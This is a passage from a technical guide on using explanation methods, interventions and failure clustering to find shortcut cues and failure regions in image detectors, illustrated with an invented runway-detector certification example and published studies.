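| What separates the runway from the taxiway for this detector? | Heatmap of the difference between the two scores | Deletion measured on the same difference |
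| Has the applicant shaped or selected the explanations? | The authority's own run on the final network | Undisclosed images, masks and replacement values |

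## Checking whether correct outputs rest on cues that hold across the domain

An applicant who has tested an explanation method can first apply it to the images that the detector gets right, because the detector may be relying on a shortcut that is present in all the collected data. Suppose the detector finds 97% of runways with approach lights and 20% of runways without them (invented numbers). If the applicant took every image at airports with lights, the test score is 97%. If one image in a hundred shows a runway without lights, the score is still 96.2%. Ten times as many images from the same airports would make the 97% estimate more precise but would give no information about runways without lights.

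Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Taking away the cue exposed the shortcut, and the same kind of test works on a detector once someone has an idea of what to take away. The applicant can proceed as follows:

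1. Compute explanations for many correct outputs in every part of the domain, because a cue may matter only in haze.
2. Group the explanations by similarity.
3. Look at images from every group, including the small ones, and note what they have in common.
4. Write down a hypothesis that a test could refute, such as "in low visibility, the detector needs the approach lights".
5. Remove the cue from images that contain it, insert it into images that don't, and measure how the output changes. Make a similar change elsewhere in the image as a control.

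Grouping is necessary because a single heatmap can be falsely reassuring. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that some heatmaps look valid even when the model uses a shortcut, since not every image contains the cue. The intervention is necessary because an explanation only suggests which cue the model uses. For example, heat on the approach lights might have spilled over from the near end of the runway because the heatmap is coarse.

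### Horses and a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9963 photographs covering 20 classes of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small local patterns in the image, and the other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision (a score that falls with missed horses and false alarms) of 80.45%, close to the network's 81.60%. Over all classes it was much weaker, at 59.99% against 72.12%, so horses looked like one of its strengths.

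The heatmaps for individual photographs differed between the two classifiers. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a line of copyright text naming the source. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag, and researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing it.

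Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier reported a horse. These edits are individual examples, but across the test set this classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than the edits because the tagged photographs came from one online archive and may have been alike in other ways.

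Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them. The program shrinks each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid and connects it to the heatmaps most similar to it. It records the connections in a matrix W, with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 for every other pair. D is a second matrix with the number of connections of each heatmap on its diagonal. In the simplest version, the program calculates the eigenvalues, a set of characteristic numbers, of

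L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if four heatmaps are connected only in pairs, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a weak connection of strength 0.1 between the second and third changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The jump after the second value still indicates two groups, although they are no longer completely separate.

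SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images: horse and rider, hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings, tags in portrait photographs, and tags in landscape photographs. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single connected group, as did the photographs themselves, so sorting the photographs without explanations would not have singled out the tag.

The team already knew about the tag, so finding it again was an easy test. A better test was the aeroplane class, on which the neural network scored 88.08%. One small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom borders of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs by copying their border pixels, which left smooth blue bands above and below aircraft photographed against the sky. People had looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes and missed this.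 The team tried five other ways of making the images square, and each lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise at the borders lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping did. The network was using the borders as a shortcut, but it still relied mainly on the aircraft.

The horse data also show how an applicant can blame the wrong cue. Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, but the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and riders. Horses photographed head-on in mid-jump have tall, narrow outlines, which happened to occur alongside hurdles. Similarly, a detector might do better at airports with approach lights because those airports repaint their markings more often.

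### Shortcuts in newer image models

Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. These models also use shortcuts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with shortcuts that earlier research had reported, such as graffiti for "freight car". For each class, it used a single image to trace the cue to an internal feature. Switching off that feature made the model less dependent on the cue, with minimal loss of overall accuracy. Intervening inside the network rather than editing the image helps when a cue is hard to paint out.

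The shortcuts were known beforehand, so the search was easier than an applicant's would be. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to find shortcuts without human inspection. It looks for features that a model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased environment, and gives freight cars and hummingbirds as examples. For a runway detector, the unbiased environment would have to be the declared domain, so the search can work only if someone has first described that domain well.

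Two further results matter to anyone who retrains a network or starts from one trained by others. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removed image patches one at a time and checked whether the important ones lay on the object. Models with the same architecture differed substantially in their use of shortcuts, depending on their training. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are widespread in models that learn without labels, including foundation models, the large general models on which developers build specialised ones. An applicant who starts from a foundation model can inherit a shortcut that is absent from its own runway images.

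### Chest X-rays at another hospital

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that recognised COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Most took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to see what the networks learned.

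Dataset I combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones that others had gathered from publications and websites. Dataset II used sources that looked more alike, with 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positive ones from the same regional hospital system. The networks did well on new images from the dataset they were trained on. Networks trained on Dataset I lost half of their predictive performance when they were tested on Dataset II. Performance also dropped sharply for networks trained on Dataset II and tested on Dataset I, so choosing the sources more carefully had not solved the problem.

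DeGrave and colleagues considered other causes of the drop in performance. Simpler models generalised no better, which suggests that excessive complexity was not the cause. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since images in publications tend to show clear signs of it, while many of the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

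Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. As a second explanation, the team trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into ones resembling the positive set, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also frequently added or removed the side markers. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the other class.

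To test these suspicions, the team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In another test, on a negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. As a control, they made 1000 similar changes with random patches of the same size. The log odds in the table are the natural logarithm of the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the last column follows from the published p-values.

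| Edit | Change in log odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the marker from the negative image | −5.63 | 0 of 1000 |
| Negative image receives the marker from the positive image | +13.85 | 4 of 1000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1000 |

A change of −5.63 divides the odds by about 280, and a change of +13.85 multiplies them by about a million. These figures come from single images, so they show that the cue can dominate an output, but not how often it does. The random patches make the result convincing, because almost any clumsy edit might disturb a network somewhat.

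DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at a new hospital is not enough to catch shortcuts, because a shortcut that works at both hospitals also raises the score on the external test. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. In the runway example, testing at a new airport would not reveal that a network relies on approach lights if that airport also has them.

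*RoentMod* (2025) replaces editing by hand with a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays, so that developers can identify and correct shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) studies real-world X-ray shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model that connects medical images with text. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies information about the camera in the internal values of vision encoders, the networks that many image systems use as their first stage. If an applicant photographed all its hazy landings with one camera and its clear ones with another, the difference between cameras could act as a shortcut that nobody would see in the pictures.

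Developers can also search the dataset for shortcuts before they train the perception system. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", networks that respond to an image property such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset from computer scientists, but neither was in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The search covers only properties for which someone has built a detective, so it can miss other shortcuts.

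### Cues that the inspector does not suspect

The source tag was easy to recognise once someone looked at the right heatmap. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help an inspector who does not know what to look for.

Researchers planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class linked to the cue. They classed a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.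 They then compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept scores from TCAV, and lists of the training images that had most influenced an output.

When the tag was in the image, heatmaps from the bone-age network resembled an ideal map that is hot only on the tag. Their similarity to it was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the testers knew what they had planted. Heatmaps from networks that ignored the tag also showed heat on it, and their similarity to the ideal map was 0.46 to 0.61. An inspector who trusted heatmaps without an intervention would therefore raise false alarms.

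Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of networks that relied on a cue with those of normal networks, using only images without the cue to imitate an inspector who doesn't know about it. They found no conclusive sign of the shortcut. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps on bone age was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But an inspector usually has only one network and no normal network to compare it with. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for exactly those concepts, but its scores for other concepts didn't reveal them.

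The team also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). In half of the conditions, the team told participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| Participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
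| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Among those who had no warning, explanations lowered the rating from 4 to 3, but a certifier can't base a refusal on a neutral rating. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so trained inspectors might do better.

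*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation in that situation. The aeroplane borders are a more concrete counterexample, since nobody had suspected them. However, they were found in data that contained the cue, whereas Adebayo and colleagues deliberately left the cue out of their test for unknown shortcuts. An applicant usually has data that contain the cue, because a network can learn a shortcut only if it is present in the training data. Even so, people reading heatmaps one at a time had missed the borders, and clustering will not help with a diffuse cue that leaves no clear trace in any heatmap. Work on better tools includes *SPELUNKA* (2026), a framework for finding unanticipated associations in vision-language models.

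For an approval, the experiment supports using explanations for some cues and interventions for others. Explanations are fairly good at checking a visible cue that someone has named, so the applicant should provide a long list of suspected cues, and the authority should add its own. The list should include the conditions that the applicant left out of its domain table. For diffuse cues such as blur or colour, it makes sense to skip the heatmap and intervene directly.

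### Checking against what experts know

Domain knowledge can suggest which cues to suspect and supply rules to check. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) starts from safety requirements in ordinary words, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A pedestrian detector has no output for eyes, so nobody can check this rule from its outputs alone. Schwalbe therefore attaches a small linear model to one layer of the network and trains it on a few labelled images to mark where the eyes are, without changing the detector.

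A tester can use such concept models to check whether the network represents concepts that matter for the task, and whether its representation stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a pedestrian's size. The tester can also write the requirement as a rule in fuzzy logic, where statements have truth values between 0 and 1. In one common version, "if A, then B" has the value max(1 − A, B).

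One possible rule is "if there is a runway here, then there are runway edges or markings here". In an invented landing image, the detector gives the runway a score of 0.95, but the concept model gives edges or markings a score of only 0.1. The rule's value is max(1 − 0.95, 0.1) = 0.1, so the image deserves inspection even though the detector was right. Schwalbe reports that such rule scores uncovered a substantial number of errors in object detectors during operation.

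A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one because it shows that the network contains information about markings, but the output might still depend on the lights. In Schwalbe's safety argument, concept checks address faulty internal logic, and the applicant needs other evidence on generalisation and robustness. The rules also cover only what experts thought of, so cues they didn't suspect are as hard to find as before.

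### Testing for the approach lights

Our invented applicant now examines the correct detections in its low-visibility cells. The source tag and the smooth borders that SpRAy found sat in nearly the same place in every image, but a runway moves and grows during an approach, so a fixed grid would group the heatmaps by the runway's position. The applicant therefore first shifts and scales each heatmap so that the runways line up. Two large groups then appear, one with heat on the runway edges and markings and one with heat on the approach lights.

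To test the hypothesis that the detector needs the lights in low visibility, engineers take 400 correct detections from each visibility band and replace the lights in the images with natural-looking ground. As a control, they repaint an equally large strip beside the lights. All numbers are invented.

| Edit | Runways still found, high visibility | Runways still found, low visibility |
|---|---|---|
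| Lights removed | 394 of 400 | 252 of 400 |
| Strip beside the lights repainted | 398 of 400 | 395 of 400 |

In low visibility, the detector loses 148 detections when the engineers remove the lights and 5 in the control. The engineers also insert lights in front of taxiways and roads in 400 low-visibility images where the detector had correctly reported no runway. The detector then reports a runway in 46 of these images, compared with 2 when they insert a patch of random texture instead.

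Edited images may contain traces of the editing, so the applicant confirms the result in flight. The same approach is flown twice within a few minutes, once with the lights on and once with them off, because a comparison between airports with and without lights would also reflect differences in runway width and maintenance. If the detector finds the runway on 48 of 50 flights with the lights on and on 31 of 50 with them off, the flights support the result from the edited images.

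The applicant adds an attribute with two values to its domain table, "approach lights on" and "approach lights off or absent", which doubles the number of cells from 144 to 288. It then withdraws the 48 cells that combine low visibility with no lights, leaving 240. The operating condition becomes "below 8 km visibility, use only when the approach lights are on", which a crew can check from the airport chart and current notices. The medium-visibility cells without lights stay in the declared domain only if they pass their own tests.

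Narrowing the domain deals with the missed runways, because the detector's cue is then always present. It does not deal with the 46 false runways, because a row of lights can appear in front of something else even at an airport with good approach lights. To guard against false runways, the applicant needs either a separate check, such as a comparison with the surveyed runway coordinates, or a detector retrained on images that break the link between lights and runways. The applicant would have to repeat the whole search on a retrained detector.

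## Turning explained failures into a description of where the system fails

The search for shortcuts began with correct outputs, but the applicant also has wrong outputs, which point more directly to where the actual domain ends. In the invented example, engineers run the runway detector on 10,000 labelled frames (single camera images) from the 240 cells that remain in the declared domain. The detector misses the runway in 200 frames, or 2%, meaning that it reports no runway in a frame that shows one. Crews notice this error, but they don't notice when the detector reports a runway in the wrong place. The applicant would have to repeat the whole procedure for that second kind of error.

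A folder of 200 images is of little use to a crew. To turn it into a description of a failure region, the applicant can take five steps:

1. Collect the failures and record the attribute values of every frame, including the frames that the detector got right.
2. Explain each failure and group the failures whose explanations are similar.
3. Describe each group in the attributes of the declared domain.
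4. Generate or collect new cases inside the description and just outside it, and vary the suspected cause.
5. Fix the wording of the description, then measure the failure rate on fresh data.

Step 1 includes the correct frames because a condition common among the misses may be just as common in the other frames. If 70% of the misses show a dry runway, but so do 70% of all frames, then the miss rate is the same on dry runways as on others.

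### Grouping the failures

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) automated the grouping for IEE, which develops driver-monitoring cameras. The method, HUDD, computes heatmaps for the network's internal layers, which tend to ignore the background of an image. It rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, then measures the distance between two heatmaps as the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. For example, the two-value heatmaps (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4) are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart.

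The program starts with each failed image in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups that stay most uniform when combined. It chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting brings little gain. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most compact groups.

A network that classified a driver's gaze into eight directions got 5,371 test images wrong, and HUDD sorted them into 16 groups. An engineer who looks at five images from each group inspects only 80. In some groups the gaze lay close to the border between two directions. In another the eyes looked straight ahead, and more training would not have fixed those errors because the designers had not specified a class for that direction.

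The gaze images came from a simulator, so the team knew the settings behind each one and could check the groups against them. For three networks, they listed in advance the values at which they expected errors, such as a gaze angle on a class border. A group counted as explained if, in one of these settings, its images varied at most half as much as all the failures and their average lay near a listed value. This held for 13 of 15 groups for gaze (the paper gives 16 elsewhere), 8 of 14 for open and closed eyes, and 15 of 17 for head position. Most groups therefore matched what experts expected, but the check is less informative about causes that no expert had thought of.

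HUDD needs access to the network's internals. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) notes that companies often buy finished networks they cannot modify, which rules HUDD out, and that comparing heatmaps takes a lot of computation for large layers. A certifier without the detector's weights could not use HUDD either.

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead group images by what they show. They consider reading heatmaps by hand slow and prone to confirmation bias. One weak subgroup they describe is patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. Doctors treat the condition with drains, so some networks learned to rely on the drain and often failed on patients without one.

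Domino uses a model, trained on images paired with text, that converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers. An image and a phrase that fits it get similar lists. Domino looks for groups of images that have similar lists and on which the network makes similar errors. It then names each group with the phrase that fits best, such as "a runway with reflections", so the engineer doesn't have to guess what the images have in common.

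To test this, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tasks from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak subgroup. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. An applicant can use the subgroups it finds as starting points for investigation. But because Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known subgroups, an authority shouldn't accept a search that finds nothing as evidence that no failure region exists. The names also depend on the text model, which may not correctly link the words "wet asphalt" to how it looks from 5 km away.

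Our applicant has access to the detector's weights and uses heatmaps. For each miss, it takes the true runway box as the target and colours the areas whose removal raises the runway score, so the heat marks whatever held the detection back. After aligning the heatmaps as before, it obtains these groups (all numbers invented):

| Group | Misses | Where the heat lies | Shared attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
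| Glare | 112 | Bright patch on the runway | Wet surface and low sun in 108 |
| Faint runway | 46 | Weak and scattered | Farthest distance band and worn markings in 41 |
| Dark patches | 24 | Near end of the runway | None found |
| Remainder | 18 | No pattern | None found |

### From a group to a rule

The glare group suggests two attributes, surface and sun elevation. To see whether one of them would be enough, the applicant counts the misses among all 10,000 frames:

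| Surface | Low sun | Medium or high sun |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 120 of 500 missed (24%) | 25 of 2,500 missed (1%) |
| Dry | 20 of 1,300 missed (1.5%) | 35 of 5,700 missed (0.6%) |

The rule "wet surface and low sun" covers 5% of the frames and 60% of the misses. Outside the rule, the detector misses 80 of 9,500 runways, or 0.84%, so the miss rate inside it is about 28 times as high. Looking at either attribute alone would not have revealed this, because the miss rate is only 4.8% across all wet runways and 7.8% across all low-sun frames.

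Looking at individual cells would not have worked well either, because the rule covers 40 cells and each has only 12 or 13 frames on average. The pattern becomes clear only when the applicant pools the frames from all 40.

An engineer can find the rule by hand when there are two attributes, but needs a program to search when there are twenty. PART, an established rule-learning algorithm, builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most cases into an if-then rule, removes those cases and starts again. But such an algorithm predicts the more common result, and even on wet runways under low sun the detector finds the runway 76% of the time. Applied to the raw counts, the algorithm could therefore predict success everywhere. The applicant can prevent this by giving every miss a weight of 49, so that the 200 misses count as much as the 9,800 successes. Inside the region, the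 misses then weigh 120 × 49 = 5,880 against 380 for the successes, which favors a rule that predicts misses there. The applicant must still report the unweighted miss rate of 24%.

Real photographs raise a further problem, because nobody may have recorded the attributes that matter. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, use a simulator to recover them. An engineer who looks at a HUDD group may notice that every head turns left and overlook that the light also comes from a particular angle. In a simulator, both are settings with known values. Their method, SEDE, starts with HUDD groups of real images and runs three searches for each group:

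1. It looks for varied simulated images whose heatmaps lie within the group. An image lies within the group if its heatmap is no farther from the group's most central image than the farthest original member is.
2. It looks for an image close to each of these that also makes the network fail.
3. It looks for an image as close as possible to each failing one that the network gets right.

Each search creates new images by combining and slightly changing the settings of the best ones so far. PART then learns a rule that separates the failing images from the passing ones by their settings. Passing images with settings close to those of the failing ones make the rule precise. Without them, if all the failing heads were turned by more than 60° and all the passing ones by less than 10°, the limit could lie anywhere in between.

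Because the pairs are so close, PART can leave out a condition that failures and successes share. If all the images in a group show a person looking up, the passing neighbours will too, so PART will omit this condition from the rule. SEDE therefore adds the range of every omitted setting back in. In a runway simulator, "wet surface" could drop out for the same reason, leaving a rule that mentions only low sun.

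Fahmy and colleagues applied SEDE to three networks for head position and facial landmarks, for which HUDD had found 31 groups. The search reproduced 27 of the groups and led to 26 rules. To check each rule, they generated 500 new simulated images that matched it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulated images.

| Network | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy inside the rules |
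|---|---|---|
| Head position, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head position, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 rules, but its size matters more to an authority, and that varied widely. A rule describes a failure region if accuracy falls from 87.0% to 6.2% when the rule applies, whereas a fall to 79.8% indicates conditions only somewhat harder than average.

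A rule also lets engineers estimate how often the aircraft or car will meet the condition. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) treats each group of failures as a usage scenario, for which engineers assess the likelihood, the effect on safety and possible countermeasures. The runway applicant can look up how many landings at an airport take place on a wet runway with the sun between 6° and 15°, but not how many produce "heatmaps like those in the first group".

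### Testing the cause and searching for the edge

The counts link the misses to wet runways and low sun, and the heatmaps suggest glare as the reason. But a low sun also casts long shadows and reddens the light. The applicant therefore rebuilds the 120 missed frames from the region in a simulator, where the detector misses the runway in 96 of them. It then changes one thing at a time (invented numbers):

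| Change to the 96 simulated misses | Runway found after the change |
|---|---|
| Sun raised by 15° | 85 |
| Sun moved behind the aircraft at the same elevation | 88 |
| Reflection from the runway switched off, sun and shadows unchanged | 83 |
| Clouds rearranged, as a control | 4 |

Switching off the reflection restores most detections while the shadows and the colour of the light stay the same, so glare is the likely cause. Moving the sun behind the aircraft has a similar effect, which refutes the applicant's earlier claim that the sun's direction does not need its own attribute. The 24% is therefore an average over approaches into the sun, where the rate must be higher, and approaches away from it. At an airport whose only runway points at the winter sunrise, the rate could be much higher than 24%. For now the applicant keeps the wider rule, because it has too few approaches in each direction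 to support a narrower one.

The applicant also has to check just outside the rule, because the 15° limit came from a table written before anyone had seen a failure. It collects 200 real frames of wet runways with the sun between 15° and 18°, and the detector misses 4, or 2%. If the miss rate had stayed at 20%, the failure region would have extended past 15°.

Checking one limit at a time is laborious when the edge depends on several attributes. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, search for the whole edge at once. They define the "frontier of behaviours" as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. Their tool, DeepJanus, varies a model of the input, such as the curves that make up a handwritten digit or a road, instead of altering pixels.

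The search scores each pair in two ways. The first score rewards pairs that differ from those already found and whose two members are close together:

F₁ = distance to the nearest stored pair − k × distance between the two members

Here k sets how much closeness counts. The second score uses each member's margin, which is the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. The margin is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. F₂ is the product of the two margins if that product is positive, and −1 otherwise. The search looks for a small F₂. Margins of 0.3 and 0.1 (both answers right) give an F₂ of 0.03, as do margins of −0.3 and −0.1 (both wrong). F₂ falls to −1 only when one answer is right and the other is wrong, which means that the edge runs between them.

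Riccio and Tonella tested DeepJanus on a digit classifier and on a simulated car that steered by camera, using a well-trained and a poorly trained version of each. For the well-trained car, the frontier consisted almost entirely of roads that broke American guidelines for highway design. For the poorly trained one, it included many roads that met the guidelines. An authority needs to compare a system's actual domain with its declared one in the same way. The runway detector's declared domain starts with the sun at 6°, so a failure at 12° counts against it but a failure at 3° doesn't.

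The driving scenes varied only the shape of the road, always on a clear day, so the results do not show how well the search handles changes in weather. DeepJanus also returns pairs of examples without a description. As Fahmy and colleagues point out, somebody still has to look at the pairs and work out what they have in common. The applicant could use PART for this, giving it the simulator settings of both members of each pair.

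### The failure rate on fresh approaches

The applicant chose the region because its miss rate was high, so chance may have inflated that rate. The applicant therefore keeps the rule unchanged and collects 300 new frames of wet runways under low sun. The detector misses 66 of them, or 22%.

If the frames were independent, the standard error of this rate would be

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.22 × 0.78 / 300) ≈ 0.024

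A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 17.3% to 26.7%. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%, gives nearly the same result here, 17.7% to 27.0%.

But the frames are not independent. They come from 30 approaches with ten frames each, and the sun, the water on the runway and the camera hardly change within an approach. If glare hides the runway in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. All 66 misses come from 11 of the approaches, with four to eight in each.

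Statisticians describe this similarity by the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if two frames from the same approach are no more alike than frames from different approaches, and 1 if all the frames in an approach always give the same result. For these data ρ is about 0.5. With m frames in each approach, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

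The interval becomes 11% to 33%, more than twice as wide. Its lower end is still 13 times the 0.84% measured outside the region, so the system does fail more often inside the region, but the applicant knows the failure rate there only roughly.

Recording more frames on the same flights would hardly help. With 100 frames from each of the 30 approaches, the applicant would have 3,000 frames, equivalent to about 59 independent ones. With ten frames from each of 60 approaches, it would have 600 frames, equivalent to about 109 independent ones. An authority should therefore ask for the number of approaches before the number of frames. It should also ask where and when the approaches took place, since several approaches to one airport on the same morning share the same puddles. A fresh sample is safest if it comes from other airports on other days.

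Counting by approach also gives a figure that is more relevant to a crew. The detector missed the runway in 22% of the frames, but 11 of the 30 approaches (37%) had at least four missed frames. Whether four missed frames matter depends on how long the system can use earlier positions in place of new detections.

### Rules that fit noise and groups without a name

A program that tries enough rules will find some that fit by chance. The six attributes in the applicant's table have 16 values, which form 104 permitted pairs. Trying every value and every pair means testing 120 rules. If none of them were related to the misses, about six would still pass a test at the usual 5% level.

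Miss rates are especially unreliable in small cells. A cell with 2 misses in 8 frames has a miss rate of 25%, slightly above that of the glare region. If every frame had the same 2% chance of a miss, about 1% of such cells would have two or more misses, or two to three cells out of 240. The glare region had 120 misses in 500 frames, where a 2% rate would produce about 10. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, even allowing for correlation between frames from the same approach. The rule about distant runways with worn markings rests on fewer misses, so it needs to be tested on its own fresh sample.

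Images can also share features unrelated to the failure. Fahmy and colleagues warn that a search might produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned by 45°, although eye colour does not affect the output. SEDE's first search therefore favours varied images. But varied simulated images cannot make up for a narrow set of real failures. The real images used to test the two head-position networks all showed one person, so all the failures shared any peculiarity of that face. The runway applicant would have the same problem if most of its wet approaches under low sun were at one airport.

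Some groups have a clear cause that no attribute describes. In the HUDD study, two groups of head-position failures showed people with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked. Some groups of failures on open and closed eyes showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator had no setting for. People recognised these features in the images, but a rule learner given only the simulator's settings could not have described them.

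The applicant's third group is of this kind. Its 24 heatmaps highlight dark patches at the near end of the runway, which an engineer recognises as rubber that landing aircraft have left on the markings. The domain table has only "fresh" and "worn", and crews at different airports may have applied these words differently to rubber. The applicant can add an attribute for rubber deposits, relabel the old frames and test the new rule like any other. The last 18 misses, 9% of the total, still have no description. The applicant should report that share, because an authority might otherwise assume that the rules account for every failure.

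### Simulated failures and real cameras

A simulator can produce failures in conditions that are unlikely to occur in real use. One of HUDD's groups for the gaze network contained head positions that a driver is unlikely to adopt. The team traced these to its limited control over the simulator. A rule based on such a group would exclude conditions that the system is unlikely to meet.

Simulators can also lack the cause of a real failure. For one of its groups, SEDE found no failing simulated images, possibly because the real people were wearing jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. In the invented example, the detector found the runway in 24 of the 120 rebuilt frames, although it had missed the runway in the real ones. Something in the real versions of those 24 frames, perhaps water on the lens, is missing from the simulation.

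Failure rates also transfer poorly from simulated to real images. The head-position network trained with the simpler simulator was right on 87% of simulated images but only 52% of real ones. The facial-landmark network did better on real images, with 80% right compared with 43% of simulated ones. A simulated failure rate of 24% would therefore be weak evidence of the rate in flight, even if the simulator showed the right cause.

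Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE's rules only on simulated images, so the drops in accuracy do not show that the same regions are dangerous in a real car. There is some indirect evidence that they are. The team retrained each network with images generated from its rules and measured the accuracy on real images:

| Network | Before | After retraining with random images | After retraining with images from the rules |
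|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 86.1% |
| Head position, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| Head position, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 69.7% |

The same number of random simulated images helped less or did harm, so the rules captured something that matters in real photographs. This is evidence for the rules as a set, so some may still describe regions that exist only in the simulator. For approval, the applicant has to confirm each rule separately with real images, as it did with the 300 fresh frames.

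The simulation can be slow. SEDE's three searches took 80 hours on average with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one, which needed 100 seconds per image.

### Failures that nobody has collected

All these methods start from known failures or from settings that someone has chosen to vary. In the simulator for the gaze network, very few images showed a head turned completely to one side, so a network could fail on most of those images and still perform very well on average. Clustering can make even a small group of such failures visible, but only if the test data contain at least a few of them.

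An absence of failures also means less than it seems to when the sample is small. If a detector makes no errors in n independent frames, the highest miss rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

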